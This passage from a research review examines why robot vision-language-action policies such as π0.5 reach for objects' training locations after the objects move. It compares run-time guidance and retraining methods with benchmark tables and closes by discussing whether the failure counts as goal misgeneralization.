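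Both halves of the correction contribute. In a separate set of 200 swapped Object episodes, π0.5 made 42 reaches without correction, 75 with the direct effect removed, 89 with the grounding effect amplified and 105 with both. The value of a matters little, since values from 1 to 8 gave between 98 and 107 reaches. This eases the concern that Zhang and colleagues chose the weights using some of the tasks and start states on which they later reported results. In the 280 Object episodes that shared no task or start state with the selection, the reach rate rose from 18.2% to 42.5%.

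PSG needs one extra pass over the images and instruction for each chunk, and three action-module passes per step instead of one. On a 24 GB graphics card, a query takes 0.245 to 0.257 seconds, compared with 0.154 to 0.172 for π0.5 alone. All the tests were in simulation.

PSG can only amplify information that the policy already has. In π0, attention from object names doesn't follow moved objects. Applying PSG to π0 raised the number of reaches from 0 to 6 in 500 swapped Object episodes, and no episode succeeded.

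### Strengthening the whole instruction

Counterfactual Action Guidance, or CAG, is an earlier method that Fang and colleagues designed for policies that ignore what they are told. It compares the policy's action with the instruction, c, to its action without one, u, and exaggerates the difference:

u + ω(c − u)

When ω = 1, the result is the policy's normal action. Fang and colleagues use ω = 1.5 for π0.5, which adds half the difference between the normal action and u. The training-free form gets u by running the same policy without the instruction. A second form gets u from a separately trained model that never receives instructions.

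On LIBERO-CF, where the scene stays the same and the instruction names something new, π0.5 touched the requested object in 40.5% of episodes with the training-free form, up from 30.8% without it, and its success rate rose from 13.2% to 16.8%. Fang and colleagues tested the trained form on a physical Franka arm, with ten trials per instruction, and success rose by an average of 17.2 percentage points.

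A moved object is a harder case for CAG because c − u contains the instruction's full effect, including both the pull toward the object's current location and the pull toward its training location. CAG amplifies both. When Zhang and colleagues ran the training-free form on the position swaps, reaches for the alphabet soup fell from 21 to 5 of 50 episodes. In most of those episodes, the gripper closed on the butter, which had taken the soup's old place. But reaches for the orange juice rose from 14 to 47.

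The masking tests may explain the difference. Only the soup instruction drew the arm to its object's training place through the direct route, so exaggerating the instruction should hurt with the soup and help with the juice. Over all ten Object tasks, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, with a reach rate of 26.6% and a success rate of 16.4%. CAG also lowered success on the original tasks from 96.7% to 87.7%, mostly because success on the Long suite fell from 92.4% to 73.0%.

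Zhang and colleagues also compared the methods on three of the four LIBERO-CF suites. Each cell gives the reach rate followed by the task success rate, in percent.

| Suite | π0.5 alone | CAG, training-free | CAG, trained | PSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF-Spatial | 30.3 / 24.7 | 41.9 / 34.5 | 41.7 / 32.5 | 38.8 / 30.9 |
| CF-Object | 7.4 / 5.6 | 13.6 / 8.4 | 22.6 / 13.8 | 28.4 / 12.8 |
| CF-OOD | 15.5 / 6.5 | 18.7 / 10.8 | 27.9 / 10.7 | 25.5 / 10.8 |
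| Average | 17.7 / 12.3 | 24.7 / 17.9 | 30.7 / 19.0 | 30.9 / 18.2 |

These reach rates are lower than the contact rates that Fang and colleagues published, because touching the object at any time counts as contact, whereas a reach requires the gripper to close at the object first. The two groups' success rates for π0.5 alone agree to within half a percentage point on each suite.

PSG leads the training-free form of CAG by six points in average reach but by only 0.3 points in success. So the evidence for separating the two effects comes mainly from tests with moved objects. When only the instruction changes, strengthening the whole instruction works about as well as separating the effects, and slightly better on CF-Spatial.

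### Affordance Field Intervention

A policy such as π0, which apparently doesn't locate the moved object, needs to get the location from another source. Xu and colleagues described a way to supply it in December 2025 and presented it at CVPR 2026. They call reaching for the old location a "memory trap". Their method, Affordance Field Intervention (AFI), lets the policy run normally until it seems to be trapped.

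AFI gets the target's location from other models. GPT-4o splits the instruction into stages and names the current target, a segmentation model outlines that target in the camera image, and a depth camera converts the outline into points in space. AFI then gives every small cube of the workspace a penalty that is low near the target and high near obstacles.

AFI intervenes when the hand has nearly stopped (less than 2.5 cm of movement) but is still far from the target (more than 25 cm away). The arm first backs up to the recent position with the lowest cost. From there it visits about ten low-cost points nearby, and at each one the policy proposes several movements. The robot carries out the proposal whose path has the lowest total cost. AFI therefore chooses where the arm goes, while the policy still supplies the movement that ends in a grasp.

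The table shows successes out of 20 trials on an AgileX Piper arm after a change of position. The shift sizes come from Xu and colleagues' supplement.

| Task | Policy | Shift | Alone | With AFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the carrot in the pot | π0 | about 15 cm | 6 | 13 |
| Take the lid off the pot | π0 | up to 5 cm | 8 | 12 |
| Put the pen in its slot | π0 | up to 5 cm | 11 | 16 |
| Stack one tape roll on another | π0 | up to 5 cm | 9 | 15 |
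| Stack one tape roll on another | π0.5 | up to 5 cm | 7 | 14 |

AFI helped in every row, but it's not obvious how. An arm that stopped at the carrot's old place would be about 15 cm from the carrot, and even closer to the object in the other tasks, so none of these cases meets the 25 cm condition. Many of the interventions probably happened later, for example after the arm missed a grasp and moved on with an empty gripper.

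In a separate test with measured shifts, AFI helped less when the object was moved farther. With a 10 cm shift, it raised π0's successes from 3 to 8 of 20 along one axis and from 4 to 10 along the other. With a 15 cm shift, successes rose only from 1 to 3 and from 0 to 2. The depth camera can presumably locate an object as well after a 15 cm shift as after a 10 cm one, so knowing the object's location wasn't enough by itself to ensure success.

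In simulation, AFI raised π0.5's average success on moved Object items from 56.4% to 73.2%. These scores can't be compared with PSG's 40.8% because Xu and colleagues must have used easier position changes. π0.5 alone completes only about 17% of episodes after the standard swaps.

### Ground, Guide, Act

Zheng and colleagues gave the outside model a larger role in November 2026. In their system, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, finds the object and its destination in two camera images taken from different angles, and the system triangulates their positions in space. A conventional controller moves the open gripper above the object, and the VLA takes over to descend, grasp and lift. The controller then carries the object most of the way to its destination, and the VLA lowers and releases it.

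The full system also retrains π0.5, but an ablation separates the effect of the guidance from that of the retraining, using 200 LIBERO-PRO episodes for each kind of change. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Set-up | Position swap | Paraphrase | Changed appearance | Changed task | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 20.5 | 92.5 | 81.0 | 28.0 | 55.5 |
| π0.5, always guided | 37.5 | 66.0 | 50.0 | 58.0 | 52.9 |
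| π0.5, guided in selected suites | 41.5 | 92.5 | 81.0 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| Retrained π0.5, guided in selected suites | 56.5 | 95.5 | 85.0 | 63.5 | 75.1 |

Guidance alone roughly doubles success after a swap. But leaving it on all the time lowers the overall score, because it hurts performance on tasks that π0.5 already handles. Zheng and colleagues therefore switch it on only for suites where it helped in five trial episodes per task. Those trials come from the altered suites themselves, so the method depends on advance information about the kind of change to expect, which a robot in someone's kitchen wouldn't have.

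The results with π0 make the clearest contrast with PSG. Zheng and colleagues tested the official version, without further training, on a simulated two-armed robot that passes a cube between its hands. When the cube was outside the region covered by training, π0 succeeded in none of 50 episodes alone and in 46 with guidance. A policy can evidently have usable movements but be unable to find the object.

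π0.5 alone completed 14 of 220 trials on the physical arm when the targets were in new positions, with 20 trials for each of the 11 glassware tasks. The full system, including the retraining, completed 106.

The object's location has to be accurate. When GPT-6 Astra located the object, the median horizontal error was 0.16 cm and 73.6% of assisted episodes succeeded. With an open-source object detector, the error was 9.04 cm and 16.4% succeeded. Accurate vision doesn't replace the policy, since GPT-6 Astra completed only 3.5% of 171 episodes when it controlled the arm by itself.

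### After the arm arrives

Zhang and colleagues tested how well π0.5 would perform if guided in exactly the right direction. They replaced PSG's grounding effect with an artificial push toward the object's true position, kept the suppression of the direct effect, and used the 100 Goal episodes in which the object had moved more than 30 cm.

| Method | Reach | Success |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 24% | 6% |
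| PSG | 50% | 13% |
| True-direction push | 81% | 18% |

The push brought the gripper to the object in 31 more episodes than PSG did, but only five more episodes succeeded. Some of these tasks may be impossible, but that doesn't explain every failure. With PSG, π0.5 reached the wine bottle in 39 of 40 episodes at four of the distant places and never completed the task, although two separately trained policies occasionally completed it at one of those places.

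This kind of failure also occurs after shorter moves. With PSG, π0.5 reached the swapped orange juice in every episode but put it in the basket in only 7 of 50.

Zheng and colleagues looked further into where π0.5 failed by helping it one stage at a time, using the simulator's true positions. In 390 episodes with swapped positions, π0.5 lifted the right object 42.3% of the time without help and 93.1% of the time when the gripper was moved to it. Even with that help, it completed the task in only 42.3% of episodes. Adding help with carrying the object raised the completion rate to 68.5%, and adding help with lowering and releasing it raised the rate to 71.5%. Carrying was therefore the main obstacle once π0.5 had the object. As with the plate in the Spatial suite, the arm may have been heading for the destination's old position, though the success rates don't show where it went.

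Xu and colleagues found more problems with the grasp itself than Zheng and colleagues did. In over 200 trials on the physical arm, they attribute 60% of AFI's failures to the policy making a wrong movement, such as grasping at a bad angle, after AFI had brought the arm to the right location. Another 25% came from slipping objects and other physical accidents. The results may differ because Zheng and colleagues' controller moves the arm to a position above the object, taken from the demonstrations, before giving the policy control, so the policy starts its grasp from a familiar pose.

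Some tasks also require movements that π0.5 performs badly wherever the object is, such as pushing a plate steadily across the table. When Zheng and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra choose between the retrained policy and controllers programmed for such movements, success after position swaps rose from 47.5% to 80.5%.

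## Why the demonstrations allow the behaviour, and what retraining changes

Guidance at run time corrects a policy that already tends to return to the training location. Retraining might remove that tendency, but only if the tendency increases the training loss, and it hardly does so on LIBERO's demonstrations.

### Two policies that fit the same demonstrations

Imitation learning scores a policy only on how closely it matches the recorded actions, and in the LIBERO demonstrations for each instruction, the object is always in nearly the same place. A policy that uses vision to locate the object therefore fits the demonstrations equally as well as one that reaches for a memorized location. Machine-learning researchers call such a problem underspecified, meaning that several solutions fit the data but behave differently in new situations.

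Chen and colleagues write the two solutions as idealized policies:

π_ground(a | s, ℓ) = π(a | g(s, r(ℓ)))

π_lookup(a | s, ℓ) = π(a | k(ℓ))

Here s is what the robot observes, ℓ is the instruction and a is the arm's trajectory. In the first policy, r(ℓ) is the object the instruction refers to, such as the butter, and g(s, r(ℓ)) is that object as it appears in the current scene. In the second, k(ℓ) is the instruction in the demonstrations most similar to ℓ, and the policy produces the kind of trajectory demonstrated for it. This second policy doesn't use s, so moving the butter doesn't change where it sends the arm.

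The same holds for flow matching, the training method behind π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7. Training mixes a recorded trajectory a with random noise a₀ to get a_t = (1 − t)a₀ + ta, where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished trajectory). The network then has to predict the velocity that leads from the noise to the trajectory. Under squared error, the best possible prediction is

v*(a_t, t | s, ℓ) = E[a − a₀ | a_t, t, s, ℓ]

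where E is the average over all the trajectories and noise that are consistent with the quantities after the bar. If k(ℓ) already nearly determines the trajectory, replacing s and ℓ with k(ℓ) barely changes this average. A network can therefore come close to the best possible loss without working out where the object is.

The object's starting position varies by a few centimetres across the demonstrations, so a policy that always reached for one memorised location would incur a small penalty in training. A policy can avoid this penalty by memorising the region and tracking the object within it, which is roughly how π0.5 behaves. Training on these demonstrations therefore rewards looking at the object only over the last few centimetres of the reach.

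### A small example

Suppose that only the butter's left–right position matters. If that position is the same in every demonstration, a policy that locates the butter visually and a policy that always outputs the memorised position both have zero error on the demonstrations.

Now suppose that half the demonstrations have the butter 10 cm to the left of the centre and the other half have it 10 cm to the right, so the two places are 20 cm apart. A policy that uses only the instruction has to give a single answer, c, for both. Its mean squared error is

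½(c + 10)² + ½(c − 10)² = c² + 100

This error is smallest at c = 0, halfway between the two places, where the policy misses each by 10 cm. The policy that uses the object's observed position still has zero error, so training now favours it.

The advantage is smaller if the second place is rare. With 90% of the demonstrations at one place and 10% at the other, the best single answer is 2 cm from the common place, and the mean squared error falls from 100 to 36 square centimetres.

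A flow-matching policy that ignores the image would instead go to the wrong place about half the time. It starts from random numbers, so it can produce movements to either place rather than to the empty space between them, but only the image shows which place is right. Its training loss would also stay above that of the policy that uses the image.

Training with the butter in two places doesn't rule out every shortcut. If the rest of the table changes whenever the butter moves, a policy could memorise one location for each arrangement. It would have zero error on both halves of the data, and only a test with the butter in a third place would expose the shortcut.

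### What the argument leaves open

The demonstrations permit the shortcut, but they don't guarantee that a policy will learn it. π0 and π0.5 train on the same LIBERO demonstrations, yet only π0.5 clearly attends to a moved object when the instruction names it. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, keeping the language model's weights fixed roughly doubled π0.5's success on swapped Object items, with no change to the demonstrations. So other factors, such as earlier training or the choice of which weights to update, must also affect which of the two solutions a policy learns.

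One possible explanation is that networks tend to learn simple patterns first. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses this tendency to explain why policies often rely on a scene's appearance rather than the instruction. Linking ten names to two slots is plausibly easier than learning to find ten objects anywhere on the floor, but a policy built on a vision-language model may start out able to find them. It is unclear from this argument which of these matters more.

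### More demonstrations of the same kind

If both solutions fit the demonstrations equally well, adding more demonstrations shouldn't help. Chen and colleagues tested this by training π0.5 on 25%, 50% and 100% of the original LIBERO demonstrations, with the number of training steps fixed. The table shows the success rate, in percent, after a position swap. The last column shows the success rate on the standard test for the model trained on all the demonstrations.

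| Suite | 25% of data | 50% | 100% | Standard test, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 53.6 | 57.4 | 55.4 | 90.0 |
| Object | 39.6 | 35.8 | 23.8 | 97.8 |
| Goal | 36.0 | 40.8 | 40.2 | 93.6 |
| Long | 14.4 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 94.4 |

Quadrupling the data barely changed the scores on three suites, and the Object score fell. That fall may be partly chance, because each column comes from a single training run and Object scores vary a lot between runs. Training on a larger share of the data never brought swap success within 34 points of success on the standard test.

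Reinforcement learning didn't help either. In this training, the policy acts in the simulator and receives a reward when it succeeds, so it can learn movements that no person demonstrated. Chen and colleagues continued training the same model this way. Its success during training rose from about 80% to 88%, but its scores after swaps stayed within four points of their earlier values. The training scenes still had every object in its usual place, so reaching for that place earned as much reward as locating the object.

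### Diversity within and between datasets

Large robot datasets have a related problem because they pool smaller collections that differ in camera angle, background and tasks. Xing and colleagues analysed 27 collections from Open X-Embodiment and found little variety within each collection and little overlap between them. A policy can then use the camera angle to recognise the collection, and the collection to guess the task.

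They measure the resulting correlation between two factors, such as the task and the camera angle, on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (each reveals the other). For two equally large collections that share no tasks and no camera angles, it is

4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of both factors within both collections, measured as entropy in bits. If each collection has one task and one angle, C is 0 and the correlation is 1. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common angles, C is 8 and the correlation falls to one third. Overlap between the collections lowers it further. The formula assumes that the two factors are independent within each collection.

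Xing and colleagues tested these ideas on LIBERO-Spatial. They trained policies on data with two halves, each pairing a different range of camera angles with a different set of object positions, then tested them on the swapped pairings. When there was little variety within each half, the policies failed completely and performed the task paired with the camera angle in training. Adding variety within each half, or making the halves more similar, reduced this error in MiniVLA (a small relative of OpenVLA) and in π0. Varying object positions didn't help a third policy, which received no instructions.

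Adding variety carelessly can lower a policy's success. In one of their experiments, they raised the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each task its own angle. MiniVLA's success on the crossed combinations dropped to zero because the angle now identified the task. The two slots in LIBERO-Object have the same flaw. Each item always has the same slot, so the second slot doesn't stop the policy from linking names to places.

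On a physical arm, Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on two objects, each filmed from its own camera position. When they swapped the camera positions, π0 succeeded in 20% of trials. After they added demonstrations of a third object filmed from both positions, it succeeded in 75%, and the tendency to follow the camera angle disappeared. Demonstrations therefore don't always need to vary every object in every way. But these experiments concern a link between camera angle and task, and nobody has shown that moving a few objects in the demonstrations would teach a policy to find the others.

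### Equivariant Counterfactual Training

Chen and colleagues applied the argument directly in a method called Equivariant Counterfactual Training (ECT). It pairs each demonstration with a counterpart that has the same instruction but a different scene and a different correct movement. To make the counterpart, they mirror or shift the objects in the simulator and transform the recorded path of the hand in the same way. A controller then carries out the new path, and they keep the result only if the task succeeds.

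The second part of the method is the loss:

L(s, ℓ, a) + L(s′, ℓ, a′)

L is the ordinary imitation loss, s and a are the original scene and movement, and s′ and a′ are the changed ones. The instruction ℓ is the same in both terms. Both versions contribute to the same update, with no new kind of penalty, so an update that fits one movement better but the other worse reduces the combined loss only slightly.

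The table shows the percentage success rate after position swaps, averaged over three training runs. All models are versions of π0.5 with a fixed language model and the same number of training steps.

| Suite | Original data | ECT data | ECT data and loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 52.7 | 72.1 | 74.4 |
| Object | 38.3 | 71.1 | 70.8 |
| Goal | 41.3 | 51.8 | 55.5 |
| Long | 12.7 | 29.5 | 34.7 |
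| Mean | 36 | 56 | 59 |

The data account for 20 of the 23 points gained. Success on the standard test of familiar tasks stayed within about one point of the original or improved.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the new training scenes had reproduced the test scenes. Every swapped layout was at least 6.4 cm from the nearest mirrored or shifted one, averaged over the objects in a scene. This rules out copies of whole layouts, but an individual object could still have appeared near its test position.

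The method works less well in other setups. GR00T-N1.7, trained on the ECT data of all four suites with the ordinary loss, completed 38.2% of swapped Spatial tasks but only 7.0% of swapped Object tasks. When Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 on the Object suite alone, swap success was between 1.0% and 7.6% with the versions of the ECT data that preserved the model's normal skill. The four-suite model, whose training data included the same kinds of counterpart, reached about 71%. Pairing an instruction with several locations is therefore not always enough. The single-suite runs also updated different weights, so it's unclear whether the extra suites made the difference.

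### When the camera can't tell the scenes apart

Training π0.5 on the first ECT data for the Object suite cut its success on the original tasks from 94% to 24%. Chen and colleagues had mirrored each scene front to back. They attribute the drop to this mirroring, which changes the correct movement but leaves the main landmarks in similar parts of the camera image. The instruction no longer determines the movement, and the policy can't easily see which of the two movements is right.

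Two variations support this. Mirroring left to right, which moves the landmarks across the image, kept success at 93%. Mirroring front to back and then shifting the scene kept it at 97%.

Confusion between two movements may not fully explain the failure, because a policy that picked one movement at random and kept to it would still succeed about half the time. But π0.5 makes a new prediction after every few actions, so it could also switch between the two movements partway through a reach. Whatever the cause, the failure adds a condition to the small example, where the policy that uses the image has zero error only because the image reveals where the butter is.

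### Four layouts on a physical arm

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment on a UR5e arm, in which Chen and colleagues kept the number of demonstrations at 400 and changed only how they were distributed across layouts. The task was to put one of four objects in a box. The standard model learned from 100 demonstrations per object in a single layout. The ECT models learned from 25 per object in each of four layouts, which people set up and demonstrated by hand.

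| Test | One layout | Four layouts | Four layouts, ECT loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layout | 40 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Objects and box at new positions | 3 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| New can at new positions | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The positions in the second row weren't in any of the training layouts. A policy that had only memorised four places per object, one for each layout, should have done badly there. The new positions may lie between or near the trained ones, so the result doesn't show that the policy can find an object anywhere within reach.

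Most of the improvement again comes from varying the layout. The loss added five successes in 40 trials, which could easily be chance. CALVIN, whose demonstrations already vary the layout, provides stronger evidence for the loss. Pairing its existing demonstrations raised π0.5's rate of completing five tasks in a row from 58% to 76%, although each figure comes from one training run.

On the physical arm too, the amount of data mattered far less than its variety. A standard model trained on a quarter of the single-layout data completed 1 of 50 trials at new positions (including those with the new can), while the same model trained on all of that data completed 3 of 50.

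### Over 20,000 trajectories without a moved target

The training set that Fei and colleagues built for LIBERO-Plus contains over 20,000 successful trajectories but no examples of a moved target. Training on it still raised OpenVLA-OFT's layout score from 68.7% to 77.6%.

The set lacks such examples because the researchers made it by replaying the original recorded actions in altered scenes and keeping only the episodes that succeeded. This works when the lighting or the camera changes, because the old movement is still correct. If the target moves more than a few centimetres, the old movement misses it and the filter discards the episode. Fei and colleagues left out changes of target pose because they couldn't generate reliable trajectories for them. ECT avoids this problem by transforming the movement along with the scene.

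The other scores improved more for conditions that the training data varied. Success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under new camera viewpoints, which the training set included, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting poses of the arm, which it didn't include.

### RSS and APT

Zhang and colleagues compared π0.5 with two methods that change how a policy is trained. RSS strengthens the influence of the instruction relative to what the policy would do from images alone. APT changes the order in which a policy learns to use images and language. Each cell gives the reach rate and then the task success rate, in percent.

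| Test | π0.5 | RSS | APT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position swap, Object | 22.0 / 16.6 | 78.8 / 54.8 | 12.4 / 10.6 |
| Position swap, Goal | 75.8 / 33.2 | 66.8 / 30.2 | 64.0 / 7.2 |
| Position swap, Spatial | 90.0 / 45.2 | 90.4 / 53.2 | 88.4 / 38.6 |
| Goal object moved 20–30 cm | 55 / 57.5 | 100 / 90 | 67.5 / 10 |
| Goal object moved over 30 cm | 24 / 6 | 46 / 20 | 12 / 4 |

RSS does better on swapped Object items than any other method in the comparison, including run-time guidance, but reaches fewer swapped Goal objects than the standard π0.5. Its scores show that further training can teach a policy to reach places where π0.5 fails, but not which part of the training is responsible, because the comparison covers only the finished models.

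Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a different diagnosis in *APT*. In robot data, hundreds of images and actions share one instruction, so a new action module can learn to predict movements from images and ignore the words. They therefore train the module in two stages. It first learns from images and actions alone, with the vision-language model fixed. They then add the instruction and extra layers to process it, and train the whole module on images and instructions together.

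In their own test, the best version of APT averaged 27% over position swaps and changed tasks on all four suites, compared with 11% for π0.5. But the 11% comes from scores published by Zhou and colleagues, including the changed-task scores that the faulty loader made almost worthless. With the corrected scores from Chen and colleagues, π0.5 averages 26%, one percentage point below APT.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues also describe a trade-off with LangForce, a method that makes actions depend more on the instruction. In their table, it did better than π0.5 on changed tasks but worse when objects moved. The faulty loader makes the changed-task result unreliable, but Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with APT itself. It reached the requested object more often than π0.5 when the instruction changed (50.1% against 44.6%) and less often after position swaps (54.9% against 62.6%, averaged over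 three suites).

Underspecification may explain this. Learning from images first may help a policy use new wording, but if each object name is still paired with only one location, neither stage teaches the policy to prefer the object's current position. APT also uses a different vision-language model from π0.5, so training order may not be the only cause of the lower scores.

### PerturBot

In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (October 2026) trained π0.5 to put requested objects into requested containers on a physical robot. Every scene drew six objects and three containers from a pool of 100 items, so the arrangements rarely repeated and the objects probably had no fixed training places. The policy still relied on other shortcuts. It often went for whichever object was closest to the wrist camera, and it often lifted the arm after the gripper had closed on nothing.

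Liu, Sima and colleagues made three changes to the training data:

- They inserted distractors into the wrist camera's images, away from the path of the grasp, so that the recorded action stayed correct.
- They rewrote instructions to describe the object, its position and the movement in more detail.
- They cut recordings of random movements and failed attempts into short segments and labelled each with what the robot actually did in it.

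Together, these changes raised success from 42% to 84% on 50 test scenes. Each change alone added 10 to 14 points. The next table shows the overall success rate for different numbers of demonstrations and, from a separate test, how often the robot chose a distractor placed near the wrist camera, both as percentages.

| Demonstrations | Standard: success | Standard: chose distractor | PerturBot: success | PerturBot: chose distractor |
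|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 30 | 74 | 48 | 38 |
| 250 | 36 | 70 | 66 | 28 |
| 500 | 42 | 68 | 84 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 66 | 96 | 14 |

With eight times as many ordinary demonstrations, the standard policy had a higher success rate but chose the distractor almost as often as before. Rising success on familiar scenes can therefore hide a shortcut that is consistent with all the extra data.

These tests don't measure whether the arm returns to an object's training location, and PerturBot's changes might not stop it from doing so in LIBERO, because adding a distractor or a more detailed caption doesn't change the recorded reach. The relabelled segments could help, but only if some of them happen to contain reaches to other locations.

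### Distinctions the data never vary

Retraining mostly teaches a policy the distinctions in its new data. In ECT's Spatial data, the plate and the bowl change places, but every instruction still asks for the black bowl. When Chen and colleagues changed the destination in the instruction, the retrained π0.5 completed the original placement in 3 of 30 episodes, compared with 29 of 30 for the official version. When they changed the object's name instead, both versions still picked up the bowl.

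The retrained policy has a similar weakness with verbs. Given a new verb in the Goal suite, it still completed the original task in 67% of episodes, compared with 85% before retraining. Liu, Sima and colleagues point out that new labels alone can't fix this, since calling a recorded grasp a push doesn't produce an example of pushing. Similarly, the robot can learn to recover from an empty grasp only if someone records it reopening the gripper and trying again.

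Some skills carry over despite this limit. ECT's counterparts never change the instruction, yet the retrained policy's success rate on changed tasks in the Goal suite rose from 20.6% to 35.7%. On Spatial, where no instruction names another object to pick up, the rate stayed at 22%.

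## A wrong goal or a missing ability

When someone asks π0.5 for the alphabet soup and it takes the butter, it may be unable to fetch the soup from its new place, or it may be able to and still go after something else. AI safety researchers call the second failure goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal that matched the intended one in training. Fixing a missing ability means teaching the policy something new, while fixing a wrong goal may only require changing what determines where the policy goes.

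### The CoinRun agent

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways an agent that learns from rewards can fail when its environment changes. In goal misgeneralization, the agent still acts capably, but it earns little of the reward it was trained to maximise and appears to maximise a different one. In a capability failure, the agent does nothing sensible.

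Langosco and colleagues' main example is CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, an agent would have earned the same reward whether it was trying to get the coin or to reach the end.

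The agent sometimes collects the coin by accident on the way. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a retest in which a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, only 3.63 percentage points more than a baseline agent. The study suggests that even this difference may come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from seeking the coin. Success rates can therefore mislead, as they do when a swap happens to put an item in LIBERO's other training slot.

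In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues extend the idea to any learning system, including one that learns from demonstrations. They look for a system that behaved well in training but behaves badly in the new situation, visibly keeps abilities it had before, and now performs some other task nearly as well as possible. The system must also be capable of the intended task, meaning that developers could quickly tune it to do that task. Neither definition requires a goal stored inside the system.

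Calling the robot behaviour goal misgeneralization is an interpretation of the results, because the studies that examined it most closely use other names. Li calls it spatial overfitting, Zhang and colleagues call it an instruction shortcut, and Chen and colleagues call it "instruction-action binding".

### How well the definition fits

Each LIBERO object stays within a few centimetres of one spot in training, so the intended goal and the object's old location coincided. This variation may be too small to separate the two. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then let the cheese's position vary within an increasingly large region around that corner. The agent kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large.

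Goal misgeneralization also requires a correct training signal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes it from goal misspecification, in which the training objective fails to capture what the developers want. LIBERO's demonstrations are all correct, but they leave open whether the object or the place matters, and the same paper notes that misspecification often results from such gaps. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by the system's score on its training reward, which is high under misspecification and low under misgeneralization. An arm that reaches for the old place would score badly if someone compared its movement with a correct demonstration for the moved object, so the behaviour counts as misgeneralization.

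The movement usually stays competent too. Only 4% of the π0.5 episodes that Chen and colleagues labelled had no coherent movement.

The other target is harder to describe precisely. Langosco and colleagues faced the same problem with CoinRun, where the agent might have been heading for the end wall or simply moving right. They made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, so "move right" was the better description. For π0.5, the target is probably whatever graspable object is near the requested object's training location. It can't be a fixed point, because in some episodes the arm followed a substitute 10 cm away from the old slot. For a policy that follows the scene, such as OpenVLA-OFT in the Object suite, the target is probably whatever is near the place where the scene's original target stood in training. If that place is empty, the gripper may close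 there anyway.

After objects were swapped, five of the six policies that Zhang and colleagues tested reached for the object at the training location almost every time. π0.5 did so in only about 60% of episodes, which is weak evidence that it has a single goal. But its behaviour became much more uniform when they subtracted the effect that normally pulls the arm toward the named object. In six of the ten Object tasks, the gripper then closed first on the object at the training location in at least 19 of 20 episodes. π0.5 seems to combine a tendency to reach for the named object with a usually stronger tendency to reach for the training location.

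### Evidence for retained ability

Li tested whether π0 could recombine movements it had already learned. Each of the 20 tasks in the libero-ood benchmark pairs a familiar grasping location with a familiar placing location, but no demonstration contains that pairing. For example, π0 had learned to put the cream cheese in the bowl and the bowl on top of the cabinet, but not to put the cream cheese on top of the cabinet. By itself, π0 completed 9% of the episodes.

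Li then steered it with internal states from the two familiar tasks. For each task, Li ran π0 on 20 demonstrations, recorded the vectors at the instruction's words in every layer, and averaged them. The resulting "text latent" can stand in for an instruction. When spaces replaced the words, adding the latent raised success on the Object suite from 28% to 94%. To combine two tasks with latents T₁ and T₂, Li added the following to the vectors at each step:

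(1 − 2α)(T₁ − T₂)

Here α rises from 0 to 1 during the episode. At first the addition favours the first task and suppresses the second. The addition falls to zero halfway through, then favours the second task. The table shows success rates in percent, with ten runs per task. The two groups of ten tasks come mainly from the Goal and Spatial suites.

| Method | Goal group | Spatial group | All |
|---|---|---|---|
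| π0 alone | 2 | 16 | 9 |
| First task's instruction, then the second's | 72 | 66 | 69 |
| Blended internal states | 85 | 81 | 83 |
| Blended internal states, blank instruction | 33 | 18 | 25 |

The second row is the simplest evidence that π0 can make the necessary movements, because it required no change inside the model. π0 completed most of the episodes when the instructions were switched halfway. The method worked less well for other models, with success rates of 35% for π0-FAST, 2% for UniVLA and 0% for OpenVLA-OFT.

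These results don't show that π0 can find a moved object. Most of the tasks used familiar layouts, and Li's choice of which two tasks to combine in effect told the arm where to go. In the four Goal tasks with changed layouts, π0 succeeded by going to where another object had been in training. In one of them, a basket stood where the stove had been, and the internal state for placing things on the stove made the arm drop objects into the basket.

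π0.5 provides better evidence, because Zhang and colleagues tested it on objects that had moved. Their guidance method, PSG, more than doubled the policy's reach rate for swapped Object items without supplying any location. The added reaches were also useful ones. On the swapped Object tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 83 of the 110 episodes in which it reached the item without guidance (75%), and in 204 of 263 with PSG (78%). Zhang and colleagues conclude that returning to a familiar place need not mean that a policy can't act elsewhere.

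Retraining a policy reveals less about what it could already do, because retraining may create the missing ability. After counterfactual training, Chen and colleagues' version of π0.5 carried out the changed task, at least approximately, in 48% of the 381 labelled tests, compared with 27% for the official version. On the physical arm, it completed 20 of 20 trials with swapped positions, compared with 4 of 20 for the standard model. The pretrained model can evidently learn to find moved objects from a modest number of varied demonstrations, but this doesn't establish that the standard model already had the ability and failed to use it.

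### Policies with no sign of locating the object

The case for a missing ability is strongest for π0. Neither its attention nor the masking tests gave clear evidence that it locates moved objects, and PSG barely helped it. Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system is capable of the intended task, so π0's failure probably doesn't qualify under their definition.

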